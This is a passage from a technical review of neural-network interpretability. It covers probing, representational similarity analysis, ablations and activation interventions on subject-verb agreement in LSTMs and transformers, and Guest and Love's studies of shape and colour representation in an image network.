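The probe's output also changed more gradually than the cumulative total. The total stays at 5 while the network reads the minus sign and two opening brackets, then drops to 3 when it reads the 2. The predicted values instead drifted a little at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network integrates information more gradually than the procedure does. The drift could also come from an imperfect probe. Its output is a weighted sum of all 15 activations, so it can shift when the network updates something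 unrelated to the total.

### From decodable to computed

Hupkes and colleagues argue that if a probe can accurately predict a sequence of values, the network computes those values. The probe's scores alone don't support a conclusion that strong.

The cumulative total is also the best guess at the final answer, because the numbers range evenly from −10 to 10 and those still to come average zero. The probe would therefore find the cumulative total in a network that improved its estimate of the answer with each number, even if the network arrived at each estimate in some other way.

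The values might also be easy to decode from an untrained network. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, tested this on a similar language of bracketed sums, in which every result keeps only its last digit. They probed the activation vector of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates and a separate memory cell, after the last symbol. One copy was trained to predict the expression's value, one was trained to predict its depth (how deeply the brackets are nested), and one had random weights. The table gives correlations for linear probes and for RSA.

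| Network | Value, probe | Value, RSA | Depth, probe | Depth, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Trained on depth | −0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A probe could not decode an expression's value from an untrained network, so the network trained on value must have learned to calculate it. For depth, the probe's predictions already had a correlation of 0.80 with random weights, and training on value lowered it to 0.70. Without the untrained network for comparison, the 0.70 could be mistaken for evidence that the trained network had learned to track nesting. In the RSA, depth also had almost no influence on how the value network arranged the expressions.

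The near-zero score for value may not hold for the language of Hupkes and colleagues. Their running total is an ordinary sum of positive and negative numbers, which random weights could preserve better than the last digit of a sum. However, their probes could not recover the total from the GRU's gates, although each gate also has 15 values, which suggests that not every set of 15 numbers inside the network would have given a high score.

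### Correcting a language model's memory

Neither comparison shows that the network uses the decoded value. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, tested whether a network trained on real text uses decoded information. They used diagnostic classifiers to change the network's activations and then checked whether its predictions changed.

They studied agreement between subject and verb in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. English verbs in the present tense agree in number with their subject, even when other nouns come in between. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is an attractor because it is singular while the subject is plural. They counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It was correct on 78.1 per cent of a set of difficult natural sentences, and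 on 70.7 per cent of nonsense versions with the same grammar.

For each component of the network, the researchers trained a probe on 1,000 sentences to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural from the activations at every word. They tested the probes separately on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. The table shows the average accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

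| Component | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, activation vector | 74 | 57 |
| First layer, memory cell | 76 | 58 |
| Second layer, activation vector | 90 | 62 |
| Second layer, memory cell | 91 | 65 |

Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network keeps grammatical number in the same format over time. They trained a separate probe at each word position and tested it at all the others, since a probe trained at one position should work at another if the format stays the same. The subject was at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6.

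Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions, but probes trained at any position between the two also worked at the other positions in between. The network therefore seems to use one format for grammatical number when it processes the subject and a more stable one to carry that information forward to the verb. Hupkes and colleagues used the same probe at every step of their arithmetic experiment, so they could have missed a value whose format changed.

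In sentences the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. It fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of all information about number. But with only two options, below-chance accuracy means the probe tends to give the opposite answer, so the network may have been representing the attractor's number instead.

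For the intervention, the researchers paused the network just after the subject and nudged its activations in the direction that would make the probes more accurate. With a logistic probe and the usual training error, the change is

h_new = h + 0.5 (y − p) w,

where y is 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one, p is the probability of "plural" according to the probe, and w holds the probe's weights. A confident and correct prediction makes y − p almost zero and leaves the activations nearly unchanged. The researchers corrected the activation vector and memory cell of both layers once, and then let the network process the rest of the sentence normally.

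| Test sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense | 70.7 | 75.6 |

In a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than the correct "suggests" (−5.75). After the correction, "suggest" fell to −6.44, while "suggests" (−5.69) and the words in between hardly changed.

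The correction uses the right answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the model would handle new sentences better. But it is good evidence that the network uses the information that the probes detect. A change along the probes' directions at the subject altered the choice of verb several words later and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not changed. The correction removed a third of the errors on natural sentences and a sixth on nonsense sentences. The remaining errors may need a larger correction, or they may have arisen later in the sentence.

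### Intermediate results in current language models

Researchers have since looked for intermediate results in language models that learned arithmetic from text. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter transformer, expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3. A model that follows the usual order of operations should calculate 9 before 11.

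They used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It applies the model's final output step to the vector in an earlier layer to show which word that vector would produce. In 63.6 per cent of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result was the top word at some layer, always between layers 16 and 27.

However, a linear probe could predict the intermediate result well from just after the first layer. The model had not necessarily finished the calculation there, because a high score in an early layer could come from the inputs alone. If the layer contains only the two numbers in a linear format, a probe can predict their sum perfectly by adding them. It can even approximate their product. For all pairs of numbers from 1 to 9, the formula 5a + 5b − 25 explains 88 per cent of the variance in a × b.

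Other studies probe models that write out their calculations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes on intermediate steps predicted the number the model was about to write with about 92 per cent accuracy, and the correct number with 80 to 90 per cent. The researchers treated these as separate targets because a model that makes a mistake may still represent the right result.

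*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) extends the method of Hupkes and colleagues to a model that reasons in a series of activation vectors instead of written words. The researchers trained a separate probe for every input, intermediate result and answer, at each position and each of four depths. A calculation with seven inputs required 896 probes. One early intermediate result was easy to decode at all six reasoning positions, so the vectors carry it forward.

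The question of which procedure a model follows also arises in later work on language models, which may write out a long multiplication step by step but recall the answer directly. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a way to label the two cases. The researchers change one of the partial products that the model has written and have the model add them up again. If the new sum includes the change, they label the model as following the written method. If the sum stays the same, they label it as recalling the answer. They then train a probe to predict this label from the vector just before the sum. Their labels come from the model's response to an intervention, whereas Hupkes and colleagues derived theirs from a procedure that the network might not follow.

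The clearest evidence against inferring computation from decoding comes from a small transformer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained it to convert a number N into another base B and report the digit at position D. The formula is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and mod B gives the remainder after division by B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, for example, 255 / 16 rounds down to 15, and the digit is 15. Three copies of the network averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

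Linear probes could decode the intermediate values that the formula suggests. At the position of the digit for D, the probes explained 100 per cent of the variance in B^D and 96 per cent of the variance in N / B^D, both before and after rounding. Predicting these values directly from N, B and D explained only 25 and 50 per cent. However, some of these values were nearly as easy to decode before the network was trained.

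Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the position of D. While the network processed one problem, they replaced the information that attention carries along this route with information from another problem. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in N or only in B, though it should have if the route carried N / B^D. When they differed only in D, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time.

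The output therefore receives D from this position, not the quotient, even though a probe can decode the quotient there almost perfectly. The network may still calculate a quotient elsewhere. But when Darade and Thorat searched for the most important connections, they found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which came together only at the output.

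## Number and syntax units in a language model: Lakretz et al. (2019)

Giulianelli and colleagues showed that an LSTM language model uses the grammatical number that probes detect in it, but their correction changed entire activation vectors and did not reveal which units carry the number or how those units preserve it across intervening nouns. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied both questions in the same network by ablating one unit at a time.

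The network has two layers of 650 units, numbered 1 to 1,300. It learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text and had no special training in agreement. In the agreement task, it receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and has to assign a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets".

Lakretz and colleagues wrote sentences with seven structures, ranging from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". They varied whether each noun was singular or plural and generated 600 sentences for every combination. The network almost always chose the right verb form when no noun of the opposite number (an "attractor") came between subject and verb. With an attractor, as in "the boy near the cars", accuracy was 87.2 per cent for singular subjects and 92.0 per cent for plural ones. Singular subjects may be harder because the English plural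 verb has the same form as the infinitive and is therefore more common, so a network that has not retained the subject's number will tend to choose it.

### How a unit can hold a number

An LSTM unit has a memory cell with a value C, which is separate from the unit's activation h. After each word, the unit calculates

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t C̃_t,

h_t = o_t tanh(C_t),

where C̃_t is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The three gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous activations. The forget gate f controls how much of the old value remains, the input gate i controls how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. A GRU uses a single gate to balance the old value against the new one, whereas an LSTM can set the two amounts independently.

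The table shows how an ideal unit for singular subjects would process "the boy near the cars". The numbers are simplified, since real gates never quite reach 0 or 1.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | any | −1 |

At "boy", the unit clears its cell and stores −1. The input gate then closes, so "cars" can't change the stored value. If the input and forget gates were both half open at "cars" and the candidate were +1, the cell value would become 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, and the unit would lose the subject's number. After "cars", the output gate opens and the activation becomes tanh(−1), or about −0.76. The unit has negative weights to singular verb forms in the output layer, so its negative activation raises the probability of "greets". With a plural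 subject, the input gate stays closed and the cell value remains near 0.

Unit 988 follows this pattern closely, and unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The main difference from the ideal is that their input gates stay partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

### Ablating single units

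Lakretz and colleagues found these two units by ablating each unit in turn, which means setting its activation to zero, and repeating the agreement task. Accuracy on the harder sentences consistently fell to around chance only when unit 776 or unit 988 was ablated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where ablation lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
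|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |

The ablation results are evidence that the network uses the two units, which no probe could provide. Each ablation affects only one kind of subject. Unit 776, for example, is already close to zero when the subject is singular, so setting it to zero changes little in those sentences but removes the stored number when the subject is plural.

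The effect also appears in sentences without a second noun. In sentences like "the boys openly and deliberately greet", ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent, and ablating unit 988 had a similar effect on the singular version. Ablating either unit had little effect when the subject and verb were adjacent or only one or two adverbs apart.

On an existing set of natural sentences, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while ablating 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A researcher with only this test set would probably have missed unit 988. Lakretz and colleagues argue from this that stimuli should be carefully constructed, because a natural test set mixes easy and difficult sentences.

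### Decoding number across time

The network still handled short sentences after both ablations, so other units must also encode number. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the network's activity at the subject and tested it at every other word. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, and left units 776 and 988 out of the probe's input.

Lakretz et al. scored the probe by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random sentence with a plural subject as more plural than a random sentence with a singular subject. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the two backwards scores 0.

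The AUC stayed fairly high up to the word before the second noun, then fell to about 0. A score of 0 means these units now represented the second noun's number in the same format they had used for the subject's. If they had only lost the subject's number, the score would have been about 0.5. This supports the view that the below-chance probes of Giulianelli and colleagues were detecting the attractor. Probes trained on unit 776 or 988 alone remained accurate throughout.

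The network therefore has two ways of representing number. Units 776 and 988 hold the subject's number over long distances, and other units encode the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Ablating all ten impaired agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units did.

The long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The short-range units may have outweighed them in those cases, but Lakretz and colleagues did not test this.

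### From syntactic depth to unit 1150

The gates of units 776 and 988 must open and close at the right words, which requires some information about sentence structure. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this information by training a regression to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "ten" to 6 at "teachers", then drops to 2 at "are".

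Depth usually increases with a word's position, so a probe could do well just by counting words. To prevent this, the researchers chose 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that depths from 3 to 8 were equally common at every position from 7 to 12. The regression still explained 85 per cent of the variance in depth on new examples.

This score shows that depth can be decoded from the network, but that may not be the result of training. Chrupała and Alishahi's probe predicted nesting depth fairly well even from an untrained LSTM, and Lakretz and colleagues did not report a comparison with an untrained network.

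They selected the units with the most extreme regression weights, more than three standard deviations from the mean, as candidate syntax units. But regression weights alone can't identify the units that the network relies on:

- A unit with no information about depth can get a large weight if it helps to cancel noise from another unit, as in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example of two recording channels.
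- If several units carry the same information, the regression can divide the weight among them, so an important unit may have a small weight.
- The regression is not part of the network. Even a unit that encodes depth perfectly may have no effect on the choice of verb.

Lakretz and colleagues therefore ablated the candidate units together and compared the result with ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. The model became worse at agreement in sentences with a noun between subject and verb. The p-values in five tests ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052, and only the lowest would clearly remain significant after correcting for five tests. This is moderate evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show what each unit does.

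The activity of one of these units, number 1150, rose from the subject until the verb and then dropped sharply. This happened whether adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause came between the two, even when those words included two nouns and two verbs.

Finally, the researchers examined the connections from unit 1150 to the number units. Unlike the regression weights, these weights are part of the network, so they directly affect its calculations. The researchers scaled the weights by how active each sending unit becomes. The table gives each scaled weight's z-score, which is its distance in standard deviations from the average for weights into the same gate.

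| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150's activity is positive between the subject and the verb. Its positive weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1, which preserves the stored number, and its negative weights push their input gates towards 0, which stops other nouns from changing it. After the verb, unit 1150's activity turns negative and the effect reverses, so the number units can store a new value.

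The weights and the timing fit this explanation well, but the ablation evidence for unit 1150 is less clear than for units 776 and 988. The original search ablated every unit, and only ablating 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance. Other units may therefore help to control the gates. The activity of the remaining syntax units was hard to interpret, and they had no clear connection to the number units.

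All these figures come from one English network and a few sentence types. Lakretz and colleagues report replicating the key findings in networks with different starting weights and settings. They excluded agreement across relative clauses from the ablation experiments because such clauses contain a second verb with its own subject.

### Nested sentences in networks and people

A mechanism with so few units should have trouble when two long-distance agreements overlap. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to keep the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmer" until "watches". If the number units are already storing the number of "boy", only the short-range units can represent the number of "farmer", and they switch to the number of "fathers" before "watches".

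Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked whether the mechanism is common by examining an existing Italian LSTM and training 19 more that differed only in their starting weights.

No single ablation reduced an Italian network's accuracy to chance, so the mechanism was slightly less concentrated than in English. But for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, ablating the two most important units reduced average accuracy to about chance. Ablating more units reduced it to about 10 per cent, because the networks then usually chose the singular. The most important unit had the expected gate pattern in 19 of the 20 networks, and in seven of these it encoded singular and plural with opposite signs instead of specialising in one of them. Grammatical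 gender was similarly concentrated, and ablating three units reduced accuracy to near chance.

In the main experiment, the researchers varied whether the two agreements overlap and whether the embedded one is short or long. In these translations, the embedded agreement is in bold.

| Structure | Short embedded agreement | Long embedded agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The son says that the **boy loves** | The son says that the **friend** next to the boy **knows** |
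| Nested | The son that the **boy observes** avoids | The son that the **girl** next to the fathers **loves** avoids |

The existing Italian LSTM made almost no errors on successive sentences, where its number unit can reset before the second subject. In nested sentences, it chose the correct outer verb form more often than chance. When the two subjects differed in number, it made many errors on short embedded agreements but stayed above chance, while on long ones it fell below chance, usually choosing the verb form that matched the outer subject. These results matched predictions, based on the locations and behaviour of a few units, of which sentences the network would get wrong.

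In the human experiment, 61 native Italian speakers each read 540 sentences, shown one word at a time every half second, and had to detect errors. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and a third were fillers, many with errors of another kind. Lakretz and colleagues measured how often people missed the number errors.

Like the network, people did worse on the embedded verb than on the outer verb when the two subjects differed in number, although the outer verb is always further from its subject. But moving the embedded verb further from its subject did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects in people, and they remained slightly above chance where the network fell below it (p = 0.028).

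Comparing performance with chance is less exact for people than for the network. The network had to choose between two verb forms, whereas a participant who tends to accept sentences when unsure will miss many errors without confusing the two subjects. The similarity between the network's errors and people's makes it reasonable to look for a small, specialised mechanism in the brain, but is not evidence that one exists.

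### Agreement in transformers

In a transformer, attention can move information from the subject directly to the position where the model predicts the verb, so the model doesn't need to hold the subject's number in a cell while it processes the words in between. In principle this should make nested sentences easier.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, repeated the nested tests in English with four sizes of GPT-2. The largest was almost perfect when the embedded agreement was short. Adding three words between the embedded subject and its verb brought all four sizes below chance in one condition, where a singular embedded subject sits between two plural nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are".

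The models were generally biased towards plural verbs, and the other two nouns in this condition are plural, so the models may have favoured the more common number. GPT-2 stayed above chance with a plural embedded subject between two singular nouns, whereas the LSTM failed in both conditions. These results therefore don't show that GPT-2 has the same bottleneck as the LSTM. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these scores may not hold for current models.

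In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used sentence templates from the 2019 LSTM study to examine units inside transformers. They set one unit to the value it would have if the subject's number were switched, while leaving the input itself unchanged. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For example, if this ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the unit's effect is 0.02 / 0.01 − 1 = 1.

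The transformer language models GPT-2 and Transformer-XL used two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. This resembles the LSTM's division between short and long distances. XLNet, which learned to predict words in many orders, used a single mechanism for all the structures. Finlayson and colleagues also found that agreement was spread over more layers in larger models.

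Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, later traced in more detail how the subject's number affects the predicted verb. They used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite number. In Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the most important attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) added the subject's number, represented along a single direction, to the vector from which the model predicts the verb. One unit in the same layer then responded to this direction. Its positive values promoted plural verbs, and its negative values promoted singular ones.

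The same head was the most important for Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output for a Spanish sentence with a singular subject. The model then gave a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one. Subtracting the direction when the subject was plural had the opposite effect. The model therefore uses a shared representation of number for both languages. Two other Gemma models had a similar head, although steering Gemma 2 2B completely reversed the ranking of the verb forms only for plural subjects.

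Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, identified a small set of components for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter transformer. The set has ten units at the subject, one attention head that moves the subject's grammatical number to the final position, and eight units at that position that affect the choice of verb. The ten subject units respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly distinguish singular nouns from other words.

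Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right verb as G, the average log-ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. On sentences like "the key to the cabinet", G was 3.48. Replacing the activations of the 19 components with their averages reduced G by 78 per cent, to 0.76. Using averages avoids a problem with setting activations to zero, which may already be the usual value for some of them.

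The researchers also replaced the 19 components' activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject. G fell from 3.48 to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when they changed the subject itself, so the components produced 83 per cent of the full change. One direction in the attention head's output had about as much effect as the whole head.

These components explain only part of agreement in Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues selected them partly by hand, and other parts of the model also carry information about grammatical number. The components worked on relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when the researchers added an adverb to the test sentences.

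The researchers also followed the model through training. Pythia-1b was already 99.0 per cent accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it relied mostly on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. In each of ten versions of a smaller Pythia model, the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. A model can thus reorganise how it handles agreement while its accuracy stays high, so where researchers find the mechanism may depend on when in training they look.

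Subject-verb agreement also shares units with other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" and "the girl saw herself". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of seven models at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the study selected the 1 per cent of units whose activations differed most. Each of three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of these units with the other kinds, but only 6 to 8 per cent with phenomena unrelated to agreement.

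Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. Since Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activations after the error had appeared, some of the units may detect a mismatch rather than carry the subject's number to the verb.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They patched attention heads while the models completed prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". The important heads were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar in languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't. English was closer to the first group when the prompt required the third-person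 "-s". These prompts place the pronoun next to the verb, so they don't test whether the languages also share a mechanism for keeping track of the subject's number when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

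## Shape, colour and orientation across an image network: Guest and Love (2017, 2019)

Lakretz and colleagues traced grammatical number to single units of a language model, but researchers who study image networks have more often asked which layers represent which features. In the textbook account of vision, the brain first detects edges and colours, then combines them into shapes and objects. A network that works the same way should represent simple features in its early layers and complex ones in its late layers.

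The psychologists Guest and Love tested this idea with similarity analysis in two papers. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (2017) examined when such an analysis can work. *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization* (2019) then compared the influence of shape, colour, size and orientation on every layer of an image-recognition network.

### Why brain imaging needs a smooth code

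An fMRI voxel contains roughly a million neurons. Neurons change their activity within milliseconds, but the blood signal peaks five or six seconds after they respond. The scanner therefore records a sum over many cells and several seconds. If two groups of neurons in a voxel respond with 3 and 5 to one picture and with 6 and 2 to another, the sum is 8 both times and the recording doesn't show the difference. Researchers have still been able to decode information from such recordings, such as the category of a word that someone is reading.

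Guest and Love argue that this success rules out some of the ways in which the brain could represent stimuli. Neurons with similar preferences must lie close together, at least to some extent, or the sums would not differ between voxels. The brain's code must also have functional smoothness, which means that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. If a system turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into the patterns y₁ and y₂, it is functionally smooth when

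sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂),

where sim is a measure of similarity such as the Pearson correlation. A system's smoothness score is the RSA correlation between its inputs and its outputs.

Some useful codes are not smooth. A cryptographic hash function gives each input its own output, but even a tiny change to the input changes the output completely. A brain area that worked like this would produce different patterns for a robin and a sparrow, but those patterns would be no more alike than its patterns for a robin and a car.

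Another example is a code for three features A, B and C, each equal to 1 or −1. Its eight units hold the constant 1, the values A, B and C, and the products AB, AC, BC and ABC. Any two different stimuli have the same values on four units and opposite values on the other four, so their activation vectors are at right angles. A similarity analysis would show all the stimuli as equally different from one another, even though one unit holds the value of A exactly.

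A probe can fail on this code as well. Suppose a linear probe without a constant term starts with zero weights and learns from seven of the eight stimuli. Ordinary training makes its weights a weighted sum of those seven vectors. The eighth vector is at right angles to all of them, so its score is exactly 0, which favours neither answer. Guest and Love conclude that decoders generalise to new stimuli only when the code is functionally smooth. That is slightly too strong, since a probe that has to use as few units as possible could find the unit for A.

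### Smoothness in random and trained networks

Guest and Love first measured smoothness in networks with random weights. Each network had eight layers of 100 units, and each unit passed its weighted sum through the tanh function. The stimuli were a random pattern of 100 numbers and 19 copies with increasing amounts of noise. The smoothness score fell from 0.86 after the first layer to 0.22 after the eighth.

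An approximate calculation shows why. The weights had a standard deviation of 1, so a sum of 100 products typically has a size of around 10, and tanh turns almost any number of that size into nearly 1 or −1. Each layer therefore keeps little more than the signs of its sums. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, their correlation after such a layer is about

(2/π) arcsin ρ.

A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.34 after three and 0.04 after eight. With much smaller weights, tanh would hardly change the sums and the correlation would persist through more layers. So the loss of smoothness depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of layers.

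The second test used Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 26 layers and 25 million parameters, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Guest and Love showed it 40 new photographs, five each of banjos, guitars, mopeds, sports cars, lions, tigers, robins and partridges. They correlated the activation vectors for every pair of photographs, once at a middle layer and once at a later layer.

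In the middle layer, related categories had similar vectors, so lions were closer to robins than to guitars. In the later layer, photographs of the same category still had very similar vectors, but most of the similarity between categories was gone, and a moped was no closer to a sports car than to a robin.

Activity was spread more evenly over the units in the later layer than in the middle layer. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when activity is perfectly even and approaches 1 when a few units have nearly all of it, was 0.579 in the later layer and 0.947 in the middle layer. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that only a few units in the later layer respond to each photograph and so different categories rarely share active units.

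Guest and Love see the same loss of smoothness in both networks and suggest that it is a basic property of networks with many layers. However, the random network no longer placed noisy copies of one pattern close together, whereas the trained network still grouped tigers with tigers and only separated them from lions. Training could produce this separation directly, because the labels make a tiger as different from a lion as from a banjo.

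In 2019, Guest and Love cited their 2017 paper as evidence that functional smoothness holds in the deeper layers of Inception-v3, from about two thirds of the way through the network. The 2017 paper reports the opposite in its abstract and results. *Deep Networks as Models of Human and Animal Categorization* (Love, Guest and colleagues, 2017) also describes a similarity structure that reflects categories at earlier layers and tends to break down at the most advanced ones.

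Part of the conflict may come from two standards of similarity. The formula from 2017 compares a layer with its input, while the 2019 paper refers to people's similarity ratings, in which a lion is close to a tiger. Photographs of lions and tigers need not have similar pixels, so a network needs some layers of processing before it can place the two animals together. Measured against people's ratings, smoothness could rise through the first part of the network and fall near the output. That would explain why smoothness begins only at some depth, but not why it should continue "onwards". The 2017 experiment with Inception-v3 compared only two layers, so it doesn't show where smoothness begins.

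### Adding a model of category learning

In their 2019 paper, Guest and Love combined Inception-v3 with an exemplar model, a standard psychological account of how people learn categories. This model stores every example it has seen and assigns a new stimulus to the category whose stored examples are most similar. The network's weights stay fixed and represent a lifetime of visual experience. Only the exemplar model learns during the task, and its inputs are the activation vectors from one layer of the network.

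The similarity between two stimuli is the Pearson correlation of their activation vectors plus 1, which gives values from 0 to 2. If S_J is the sum of a stimulus's similarities to all the stored examples of category J, the model chooses J with probability

P(J) = S_J^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ + …),

where the sum below the line covers all the categories. The number γ controls how decisive the model is. For example, a photograph may correlate 0.9 with a stored sparrow and 0.7 with a stored robin, so its similarities are 1.9 and 1.7. With γ = 1, the model answers "sparrow" with probability 1.9 / 3.6, or 53 per cent. With γ = 10 the probability is 75 per cent, and with an infinite γ the model always answers "sparrow".

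This rule makes accuracies at γ = 1 look low. Even if a stimulus is identical to its own category's one stored example and uncorrelated with the other category's example, the probability of a correct answer is only 2/3.

### Colour first, shape from layer 13

Young children often group objects by shape rather than colour. To look for this shape bias in the network, Guest and Love used 50 triplets of photographs from a child development laboratory, showing 10 objects against 5 backgrounds. Each triplet contains a target object, one with the same shape but a different colour, and one with the same colour but a different shape. The model stored the two matching objects as examples of separate categories, then assigned the target to one of those categories, with γ set to infinity.

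In early layers, the target was more often closer to the object of the same colour. This changed at layer 13, about halfway through the network, and in later layers the target was more often closer to the object of the same shape. Guest and Love conclude that children's shape bias probably depends on higher-level visual representations, and that a learner who relied on low-level ones would prefer colour.

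The preference was never complete, as shape won in roughly 30 to 80 per cent of the triplets, depending on the layer. Early and late layers differed highly significantly in a chi-squared test (χ² = 63.34, N = 1,300). But the test assumes independent observations, and the 1,300 choices come from the same 50 triplets in each of 26 layers, which show only 10 objects. The test therefore overstates how certain the result is.

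### Squares, circles and the choice of similarity measure

For more control over the features, Guest and Love next drew eight figures that combined two shapes (square or circle), two colours (red or blue) and two sizes. The exemplar model stored only two figures that differed in all three features, such as a big blue square and a small red circle. It then had to assign each of the other six figures to the stored figure that shared two of its features.

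When all the figures were in the centre of the image, accuracy first fell and then rose in the later layers. Accuracy for figures with the same shape as the stored example was relatively low in early layers and relatively high in late ones. When the stored figures were on the left and right of the image and the test figures were in the centre, accuracy rose through the network and the early disadvantage for shape disappeared.

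Position matters in the early layers because their activations depend closely on particular places in the image. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79 per cent of it, so replacing one with the other in the same place changes only about a fifth of the square's pixels, while changing the square's colour changes all of them. The stronger effect of colour in the early layers is therefore partly a result of where the figures were placed.

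All these differences were small. With γ = 1, average accuracy on the two sets stayed between about 50 and 56 per cent. An average of 54 per cent could reflect a weak but reliable effect, with the right category slightly more similar for every figure, or an inconsistent one, with the right category much more similar for some figures and less similar for others.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. The model did better with red and blue figures than with light and dark grey ones, although both versions have two possible values and carry the same information. Guest and Love trace this to the way the Pearson correlation treats colour.

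Suppose that a square covers a quarter of a white image, and that each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The pixel values of an image with a red square and one with a blue square in the same place have a correlation of 0.4. For two grey squares, one dark and one light, the correlation is exactly 1, because the images have the same pattern and differ only in contrast. Yet a probe could tell the grey squares apart from a single pixel, and a measure based on the distance between the vectors would also separate them. A low score for a feature can therefore come from the measure rather than from the layer.

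### Striped patches and the inverted pyramid

The change from colour to shape could mean that colour fades in the later layers, or that it remains but has a smaller effect than shape. The table illustrates the difference with a hypothetical example, giving the increase in dissimilarity between two stimuli when one feature changes.

| Change | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
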